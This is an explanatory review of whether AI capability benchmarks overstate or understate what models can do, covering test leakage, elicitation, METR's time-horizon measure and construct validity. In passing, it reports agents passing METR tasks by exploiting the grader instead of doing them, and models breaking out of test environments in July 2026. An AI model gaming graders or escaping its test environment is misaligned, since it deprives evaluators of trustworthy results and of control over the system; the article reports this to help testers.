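# Do immature AI evaluations overestimate or underestimate what AI systems can do?

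## What a capability test measures and how it can go wrong

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Most capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments rely partly on such tests to decide whether a release is safe. Whether an overestimate or an underestimate does more harm depends on how the score is used. Someone who buys a system to write software loses money if its score was too high, but when the test checks whether a system could help with a cyberattack, a score that is too low is more dangerous.

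Few researchers who study these tests are satisfied with them. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", but thinks the damage is fixable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes research on measuring AI capabilities as "immature and fragmented". It calls the result the evaluation gap, meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. According to the report, this gap exists because many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they name, scores are a poor guide to how a system behaves with real users,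 and no set of tests can anticipate every way a system might later fail.

Bengio and colleagues' report gives reasons why tests could either overestimate or underestimate what AI systems can do. It warns that leaked test questions inflate scores and that laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. It also warns that results depend heavily on the prompt and on how much computing power the model may use, so it is very hard to prove that a system cannot do something.

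Some researchers think scores run too high, because test questions leak into training data and many tests reward shortcuts. Others think scores run too low, because testers give models too little computing time and weak tools, and put in too little effort themselves, and because users later find abilities that the testers missed. Still others doubt that there is a general answer, since a broken task or a faulty grader can push a score either way and the net effect differs from test to test.

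### From task to score

In the simplest benchmark, each task is a question with a known answer. The tester sends the question to the model, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the model's reply passes. The score is the percentage of replies that pass.

Tests of longer work need software around the model, because a language model on its own only turns text into more text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model reads the current state and picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. This software, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's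 view. The budget limits test-time compute, the computation a model may use on a task during the test. It is often a cap on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by the Berkeley research nonprofit METR, describes the routine in unusual detail. Staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. This work of getting a system to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it can also involve better prompts, extra training or more compute. Staff then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, under a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they search for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, re-score them by hand where necessary, and check whether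 the token budget was large enough. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the tasks and the infrastructure keep breaking.

Each of those decisions can change the score even when the model stays the same, and Wiedmann and colleagues tried to measure by how much. They gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, along with specialist models that other scientists had published for such work. For each task they tried 432 configurations, varying the information in the prompt, the time limit, the size of the underlying language model and two other settings, and they ran each configuration five times. In the main experiments, the information in the prompt mattered more than the time limit, and more than switching from a small language model to one with eleven times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training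 sets). About 54% of the variation among genuine attempts was noise, meaning differences in results between runs of the same configuration.

The ranking changed when Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the time limit ranked first. Four tasks with limits of 5 to 20 minutes are too few to establish how large such effects are elsewhere, but the result suggests that a score reflects more than the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that a score depends jointly on the model, the scaffold, the elicitation budget, the population from which the test items come, and whether information about the answers had reached the model. Leaderboards usually report only the model's name and the score.

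### Time horizon, a score in hours

A percentage score is hard to interpret outside the test that produced it. METR addresses this with the time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, for example, has a time horizon of about four minutes. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

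Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR arrives at the number. It starts with people. METR had a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software, which METR (2026) enlarged to 228 in January 2026. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). For 29% of the tasks there were no usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and METR used an expert's value instead. Then the AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

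$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

$\alpha$ reflects how capable the agent is, and $\beta$ reflects how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 4.2 and $\beta$ is 0.6, with time in minutes. The 50% horizon is then $2^7$, or 128 minutes. For an 80% success rate the left side is $\log 4$, about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to 26 minutes. On an eight-hour task, the agent has a 24% chance of success. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are invented, but the resulting horizons are close to those Bengio and colleagues reported for the best systems of late 2025, which were just over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

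A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than have a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times can also make the horizons too long or too short. The professionals METR timed had little background on each task, and METR thinks that people doing equivalent work in their day-to-day jobs would often be faster. Measured against those people, the horizons are too long. But METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that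 accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate changed much less, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Statistical choices also affect the results, especially as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In their reanalysis, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

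By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on its task suite were unreliable. In November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

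### Too high or too low compared with what?

To call a score an overestimate, we have to say what it overestimates. The target of a test is the ability, under stated conditions, that someone takes the score to measure. People who argue about AI evaluations often have different targets in mind, which causes a good part of their disagreement.

The narrowest thing a capability test can aim to measure is how well a model performs under the test's own conditions. This is the score the same model would get, with the same scaffold and budget, if every grader worked, no answers had leaked, and the tester ran the test enough times for luck to average out. This measure is suited to comparing two models fairly.

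A safety researcher usually wants to know the best performance a model could give. A model that fails to break into a computer system on a small token budget might succeed on one a hundred times larger, which an attacker could pay for. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what better elicitation would have shown. Researchers disagree about how much help a tester can give before the help adds an ability instead of revealing one. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, the prompts ranged from only the task description to a full recipe. The score without the recipe underestimates the agent's ability to operate the specialist model, while the score with the recipe overestimates its ability to work out how to operate that model unaided.

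Employers and economists mostly care about how useful AI is in real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can check. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A test that passes such code may accurately measure whether it runs, but not whether it is ready to use.

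Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The same test can have high construct validity for one ability and very low construct validity for another.

### A test with 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model can solve 60 of them with good elicitation. Broken graders reject its correct solutions to 6 of those 60, and the token budget cuts it off before it can finish another 12, so it passes 42. The model also reproduces from memory the answers to 15 of the 40 tasks it cannot solve, because those answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, which means that information about a test's answers reaches the system by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The model's score is therefore 42 plus 15, or 57.

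The test gave the wrong verdict on 33 of 100 tasks. It still looks accurate because the 18 errors in one direction and the 15 in the other nearly cancel, leaving a score of 57, close to the true 60.

If a careful researcher then discovers the leaked answers and counts them as failures, the correction is valid but makes the estimate much less accurate.

| What the tester repairs | Score | Error against the true 60 |
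|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | 3 too low |
| Leaked answers only | 42 | 18 too low |
| Graders and token budget only | 75 | 15 too high |
| All of them | 60 | None |

The near-cancellation also depends on this model's training data happening to include the answers. An equally capable model trained without them would score 42 on the unrepaired test, so a leaderboard would show a 15-point gap between two models of the same ability.

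So far, the target has been the model's best performance. If the question is instead what the model can do within the given token budget, the 12 unfinished tasks are correctly scored as failures, so the right figure is 48 and the score of 57 is 9 points too high. Suppose also that an engineer could use only 30 of the model's 60 solutions without repairs. Then 57 is 27 points too high as a measure of usefulness in real work. The same score is therefore slightly too low for the safety researcher interested in best performance, but almost double the right figure for an employer who needs usable solutions.

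A tester has to look for errors in both directions to get from 57 to a figure anyone should trust, but research on the two kinds of error is largely separate. Studies of contamination appear mainly at conferences on language processing and machine learning, and studies of elicitation in venues devoted to AI safety. Angulo and colleagues observe that the two literatures rarely cite each other. They base this on a survey of earlier work, not a count of citations, so it is an informed impression.

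Their audit of published documents gives firmer evidence that few scores come with both kinds of information. Two outside coders reviewed developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and the disclosure figures cover 38 of these documents. Only 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, although 92% mentioned something about it. Only 5% fully reported how they had guarded against test items leaking directly into training data. The coders often disagreed about how much detail counted as full reporting, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A reader who saw the score of 57 in most of these documents could not tell the 15 memorised answers from the genuine ones, or find out how many tasks the token budget had cut short.

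## The view that scores are too high: leaked test questions

The 15 memorised answers in the 100-task example would most likely have come from the web, because developers train language models on web text and most benchmarks are posted there with their answers. Developers search their training data for copies of test questions and delete them, but the usual filters match strings of words, so they miss questions that someone has reworded or translated. Outsiders mostly cannot check for leaks because few developers publish their training data. Leaked answers can turn failures into passes but rarely the reverse, so the errors they cause are almost all overestimates.

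Leaks could also make progress look faster than it is. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, report that training sets have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, so test questions have had more chances to end up in the training data of each new generation of models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, conclude that scores systematically overstate capability and that progress on a benchmark diverges from progress in the skill it tests.

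### Five routes for an answer

The standard defence is a private test set, whose questions nobody has published. Angulo and colleagues argue that this blocks only one of five ways an answer can reach a model. Some of their examples come from medicine. Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a model can identify the gene that causes a patient's disease.

In the simplest case, the hospital's test questions and answers get into the training data, and the model can score too high by recalling them. Keeping the questions private prevents this. Filtering the training data is a weaker safeguard, because it misses reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

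Keeping the questions private does not help if the hospital's staff wrote them from published case reports that the model has trained on. The model can then recall the link between symptoms and gene without reasoning about the patient. To prevent this, the staff would have to control which sources they use, or write questions that require the model to combine several. The problem is widespread in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where experts usually have to establish the right answer in public before anyone can write a question about it.

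Choosing sources carefully doesn't prevent leaks if the answers become public before training ends. A question might ask the model to predict the responsible gene from evidence available in 2020. If researchers identified the gene in 2023 and the model's training data runs to 2025, the model can simply reproduce the answer from that data. The hospital needs questions whose answers nobody knew when training ended.

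Even a new question can follow a familiar pattern. If the training data contains thousands of examples with the same structure, the model may rely on that pattern to answer and fail when a tester changes details that should not matter. To check for this, the tester has to change the questions without changing the reasoning they require, and report the scores on both versions.

Finally, the model may find the answers during the test by searching the web or reading files left in the test environment. Safeguards on training data don't prevent this. Testers have to cut off network access, read the transcripts and watch for attempts to break out of the test environment, since some models did break out in July 2026. Benchmark writers cannot rule this route out in advance because it depends on the particular run. None of the 38 documents in the audit by Angulo and colleagues covered all five routes.

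### What one training set contained

Olmo 3 is one of the few recent models whose makers publish all of its training data, which makes it a good place to look for leaks. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of that data, made up of 1% of the text from the main training run and everything from the later stages. They converted each text into a vector that represents its meaning, found the training texts closest to each benchmark question, and had a language model judge whether each text was equivalent to the question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76% of the problems in a benchmark drawn from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Searching the other 99% of the main training text would probably turn up more.

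They then tested how such duplicates affect scores by further training Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. The model's score rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which it had not seen. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles did not improve. When they mixed the duplicates into other training text at a realistic rate, scores on unseen mysteries still rose by 10 to 11 points for Olmo 3 and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. So testers cannot rely on a held-back half of a benchmark once the other half has leaked.

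This is probably the strongest current evidence for inflation, but it has gaps. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's own training data, so the experiment shows how leaks could affect a MuSR score, but Olmo 3's actual score may be sound. The MBPP result depends on what counts as a duplicate. One match is a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise that any large collection of code will include. If MBPP is meant to measure the ability to write simple Python, a model that learned to do so from such exercises has that ability. The score is too high only if people take it to measure something broader, such as solving unfamiliar programming problems.

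The first version of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also reports that exact copies of about half of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably because of the copies. But it had already risen by about 10 points in the previous stage, where the search found no copies. Even if the copies explain all of the last rise, they account for less than a third of the improvement across the two stages.

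### Measuring inflation from outside

When the training data is secret, researchers have to infer leaks from a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to write a second test as similar as possible to the first, keep it private, and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

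The results are dated, since they cover models from early 2024. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or no accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The models with inflated scores still had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

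Zhang and colleagues suspect that the best models had also seen leaked problems but could have solved them anyway. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. A model that can solve 95 of 100 tasks can gain at most five points from leaked answers, which supports their explanation. As models improve, leaks can inflate their scores less on any given benchmark. Leaks can inflate scores most on hard benchmarks that models mostly fail.

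Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants, although for GPT-4o the difference was negligible. Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many readers took this work as evidence that language models rely more on memorization than on reasoning.

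Much of this evidence looks weaker now. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the original models, using statistics that allow for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly between the original problems and the variants. The variants also contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

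Later models have mostly coped with superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of alteration to the same 100 problems. Changes of wording and format had little effect on the stronger models, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model, had its accuracy collapse when distracting text surrounded the problem. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which covers models up to the GPT-5 series, reports larger effects from deeper changes. Average accuracy fell by 1% to 14% depending on the alteration, and it fell most when changes to a problem's meaning were combined with other changes. But a problem with a different meaning may be harder, so the larger drops are weak evidence of leakage.

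Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. They could not isolate the effect of leaked questions, because newer models are both more exposed to the test and more capable. In one data set, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. A tester can also check for verbatim recall by hiding part of a published question and asking the model to restore it. This is one of the methods in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). It needs only ordinary access to the model, but it will tend to miss leaks when the model trained on reworded copies.

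Xiao and Cheng compared models' scores on original test questions with their scores on paraphrases. They calibrated the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for the paraphrases' difficulty, they found that those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate data showed no such advantage. They then ranked 47 public models from 2023 and 2024 twice, once on the originals and once on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The largest individual gap was 16 points, for one Qwen model on GSM8K.

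So leaks barely affected which of those models came out ahead. That will reassure someone choosing between models, but it says little about whether all the scores are too high together. The paraphrase method also misses a model that trained on paraphrases. Ranking the models on newly generated questions, which can expose such a model, gave a slightly lower correlation of 0.972. Rankings are not always this stable, either. When other researchers rebuilt MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, to keep out leaked questions, scores fell and the order of the models changed, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*

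### Whether models forget what leaked

A leaked question raises a model's score only if its effect lasts until training ends. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text to which they had added benchmark questions and answers. They inserted some questions four times and others up to 144 times, and held back 10,000 for comparison. They first used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, the largest model scored 52% on the held-back questions, 68% on those inserted four times and 95% on those inserted 144 times.

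Most recent models train on far more text than that. When Bordt and colleagues continued training a small model on fresh text, the advantage faded. After five times the Chinchilla amount of additional text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no measurable gain. They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that rise disappeared within the first 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) partially replicated this work and confirmed the forgetting, although the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant.

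Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between one and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into the training data of small models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped from near the baseline to the ceiling. But when the problems were reworded or given new numbers, scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test, so the models had learned no mathematics.

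*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reconciles the two sets of results. How much a model memorises depends on its size and on the dose, which is the leaked text's share of the training data. When the dose is larger, memorising the text reduces the model's error during training by more.

A single copy of a benchmark makes up a far smaller share of the training data for a real model than for a model in a small experiment. The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens. The smallest model in the MATH experiments had 34 million parameters and trained on about 680 million tokens, so one copy made up about 0.2% of its data. Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, where one copy would make up about one part in ten million, a share some 22,000 times smaller. Larger models memorise more readily, which offsets part of the difference, but a stray copy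 of a benchmark in the web text should still have little effect on a model trained on this scale.

These findings are less reassuring about leaks late in training. A model needs to train on a large amount of fresh text after a leak to forget it, and the ZebraLogic puzzles were in the final stage of Olmo 3's training, with little or no text after them. Bordt and colleagues also have not tested forgetting directly in a very large model. They estimate from the training settings of Llama 3 405B that it has probably forgotten the first 10% of its data, but this does not establish whether it has forgotten the other 90%. They also found that repetitions have the strongest lasting effect when spread evenly through training, and Spiesberger and colleagues found stock exercises like those in MBPP in every part of the Olmo 3 data they searched.

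### Private benchmarks and rising scores

If leaked questions were the main reason scores rise, private benchmarks should stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 benchmarks and did not find it. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that any model has reached. They measure this with an index:

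$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. A benchmark counts as saturated if $S$ is at least 0.7, meaning the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, but whether the test questions were public made no meaningful difference.

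This comparison is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The index measures how close together the top models are, so a benchmark on which five models all score 40% would count as saturated even though none does well. Its standard for closeness is also loose. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had 32. Five models scoring around 90% on such a test would count as indistinguishable if they were within roughly five points of each other.

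The result is some evidence against the simplest leakage explanation, that models do well mainly because they have seen the exact questions. It is not evidence against the ways that scores could be inflated even with a private test set. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers keep optimising for the same fixed tests until their models converge, which can happen without any leak.

### Practising for the type of question

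Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* how far such optimisation can distort a comparison. They define training on the test task as any use, during training, of knowledge about the kind of task on the test. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that produces the best scores on popular benchmarks. They do not regard this as malpractice, and it can happen without any test question leaking.

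They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

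Memorised questions could have produced the same lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage when scored this way, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the reverse change, from multiple choice to continuations, nearly eliminated their lead. If the newer models had memorised the content of MMLU, they should have kept much of their advantage in the other format, so they had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

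This can mislead people about which developer builds better models. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than both Meta's Llama 2 and an older family of open models, Pythia, which scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three performed about equally well for the amount of computation used to train them. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of computation shrank by a factor of six.

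The raw scores exaggerated how much faster models had improved, but much of the apparent progress came from older models' scores being too low. The extra training closed the gap mainly by raising those scores, some of them from chance level by more than ten points, while newer models gained comparatively little, so the older models had more knowledge than their multiple-choice scores had indicated.

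## The view that scores are too high: tests that miss the ability they name

Practice at multiple-choice questions can raise a model's MMLU score without teaching it any new facts. The score then overstates the model's knowledge, which is what most people take it to measure. Cleaning the training data would not fix this, because the mistake is in inferring the ability from the score.

### An idea from psychology

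An employer can check a hiring test by seeing how well the people who passed it do their jobs. A psychologist can't check an anxiety test this way, because nobody can observe anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called an attribute like anxiety a construct. They argued that researchers should evaluate such a test by treating "this test measures anxiety" as a hypothesis and working out what else would have to be true if it were correct.

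In their example, students who score high on a test sweat more from their palms after hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores should agree with friends' ratings of how tense each student is if the test measures anxiety, and correlate with career goals if it measures ambition. A researcher who finds that the scores track tenseness but not career goals has good reason to think the test measures anxiety, although later evidence could overturn that interpretation.

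On this account, validity is a matter of degree and applies to the conclusions people draw from a score. Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They also repeat an older rule that a test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but has poor validity if coaching improves only the scores. By that rule, MMLU is a poor way to compare the knowledge of models that have had different amounts of practice at multiple-choice questions.

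### From a narrow test to a broad claim

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) used this idea to criticize AI benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world, and finds a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. They think benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation" (GLUE) are also presented as covering everything, though their contents are similarly haphazard.

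GLUE's creators began with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks for practical reasons such as licensing and complicated formats. In all the remaining tasks, the model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences. None tests pragmatics, how context changes what a sentence means. A high score is good evidence that a model can do those tasks, but the benchmark's name can lead people to conclude that the model understands language. In 2021 Microsoft described its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

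A test can also misrepresent even a narrow ability if its makers take whatever questions are easy to get. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. (This particular weakness matters less for a model that can run code.)

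Test-takers can also use shortcuts, which earn the mark without the ability. This problem existed before AI. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of interpreting data on which pupils' scores depended heavily on whether they tended to answer "probably true" or "certainly true", whatever the question. The usual evidence that language models use shortcuts is that they score lower on school mathematics problems that have been altered, but a re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues has weakened that evidence.

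Exams written for people require the largest inference from score to ability. According to *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute press release about the work of Bean and colleagues, people may credit a model with a doctor's expertise because it does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, although passing exams is a small part of what doctors do. The inference is fairly safe for human candidates, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and almost everyone who sits a medical licensing exam has spent years training with patients. The exam can leave out most of a doctor's skills because people who have the skills it covers nearly always have the others too. A language model can pass without any of that training, so questions that are a valid test for people can be invalid for models.

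### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers guard against such mistakes. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "language model" or "LLM". They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out papers that did not report how models performed on a text or image benchmark, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

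| What the review found | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 22% |
| A definition that other researchers contest | 37% |
| No evidence or argument that the test measures the ability | 47% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 84% |
| At least some tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain | 39% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

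Only about 41% of the papers gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Abstract qualities were the hardest to define. Researchers broadly agree on what it means to find a route across a map, for instance, but not on what it means for a model to be harmless.

Most papers in the review had a single main reviewer, and when two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, so it may not describe the tests that developers rely on most when they launch a model. More importantly, it counts what authors failed to report, and a test may still be valid even if the paper presenting it doesn't argue that it is. The review does not estimate whether any score is too high or too low, or by how much.

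Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability precisely, keep unrelated demands out of the test, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability. If they reuse old material, they should report its weaknesses. They should also check for contamination and keep some questions private, use statistics to compare models, study the errors that models make, and explain why the test measures what they say it does. Bean and colleagues applied this list to GSM8K as a demonstration. They found that contamination was likely and that there was no analysis of errors, but still judged it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They were more doubtful about using it as a test of logical reasoning.

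### Whether a mathematics test measures mathematics

With enough scores, researchers can check whether tests measure the abilities they are named for, much as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for anxiety. Two mathematics tests should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree with each other more than either agrees with the ranking from a history test.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and compared the rankings. Capability benchmarks labelled as testing the same ability often agreed no more closely than those labelled as testing different ones. The safety test BBQ seems to be mislabelled. It is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy rankings are closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other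 bias tests.

A likely reason is that larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the authors of the review, tries to separate the effect of size from the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure. It starts from the factor models that psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities, and adds a term for size:

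$$\mathbf{x} = L\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{w}\log n + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a model's scores on all the tests, and $\mathbf{f}$ is its level on each underlying ability. $L$ is how much each test draws on each ability, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the effect of anything specific to one test, such as confusing instructions. The second equation makes each ability depend on the number of parameters, $n$, plus a remainder, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, that size does not explain. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting from the level of random guessing, so Kearns first transforms them to straighten the curve.

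The data cover 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the tests' shared variation, and larger models scored higher on it. In the new factor model, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. One involved mainly simple counting and parsing, another involved reasoning steps and detecting sarcasm, and the smallest involved keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general ability was largely a stand-in for model size.

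The results only partly support this. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve probably accounts for most of the change. The new model's average error in predicting scores on unseen puzzles was smaller than a rival method's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A simpler calculation in the thesis is more convincing. The average correlation between the 19 sets of puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size, so size explains some of the agreement between tests but leaves much of it unexplained.

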